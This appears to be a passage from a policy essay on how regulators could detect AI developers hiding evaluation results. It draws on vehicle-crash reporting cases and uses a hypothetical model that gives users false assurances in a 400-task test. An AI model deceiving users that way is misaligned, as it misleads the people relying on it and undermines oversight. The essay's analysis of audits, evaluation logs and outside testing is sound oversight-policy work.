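Most of the failures in vehicle reporting eventually came to light because someone outside the company had part of the evidence. Honda's missing reports concerned claims that other people had made, and Cruise's failure concerned what had happened to a pedestrian on a public street. A regulator can also notice problems in the reports themselves. NHTSA noticed from the dates that Tesla was submitting crash reports late, and it began an audit. The opening document, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025), listed no complaints from the public.

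A hidden propensity finding leaves none of these clues. If the invented developer does not report its 400-task test, no victim or police officer will know that the test took place. Customers may eventually catch the model giving a false assurance, but that would not reveal that the company already knew about the problem. Fines, prison terms and protection for honest reports can influence whether the developer reports a finding, but they cannot uncover one that it hides.

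Employees could tell the agency about the 12 false statements. At least an engineer, the people who reviewed the test and some managers would know about them. Employees may also know which tests the company decided not to run, which an auditor could not learn from a list of results. But whistleblowing is rare and unpredictable, so an agency cannot plan its work around it.

An auditor could search more systematically if developers had to keep an automatic log of every evaluation, including the model, date, number of runs and outcome. If a developer ran 300 evaluations in a year and hid one reportable result, an auditor that picked 60 at random would have a 20 percent chance of including it. If reporting the result would cost the developer $1 million, the fine would have to exceed $5 million for hiding it to cost more on average. If the chance of detection were 5 percent, the fine would have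 to exceed $20 million. Software could compare the whole log with the reports, which would bring the necessary fine close to what New York and Illinois already allow for repeat violations. A developer could tamper with the log, but would need several employees to cooperate.

US law requires sponsors to register most drug trials publicly soon after enrolling the first patient, so that anyone can see when results are missing. AI companies run too many small tests to register each one, but they could register their larger tests for dangerous behavior with the agency before seeing the results. The agency would then know to ask about any test without a reported result.

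A developer cannot hide the results of tests run by outside evaluators if the evaluators must report them. Outside evaluators and government testers can also look for the behavior themselves, whether or not the developer ever did, which is why the EU's power to demand access to a model is valuable. If officials gave the invented model 400 similar tasks and it still made false statements at a rate of 3 percent, they would have about a 98 percent chance of seeing at least six false statements. That result would expose the flaw, but officials would still need the log or an employee willing to talk to learn whether the developer had known about it.
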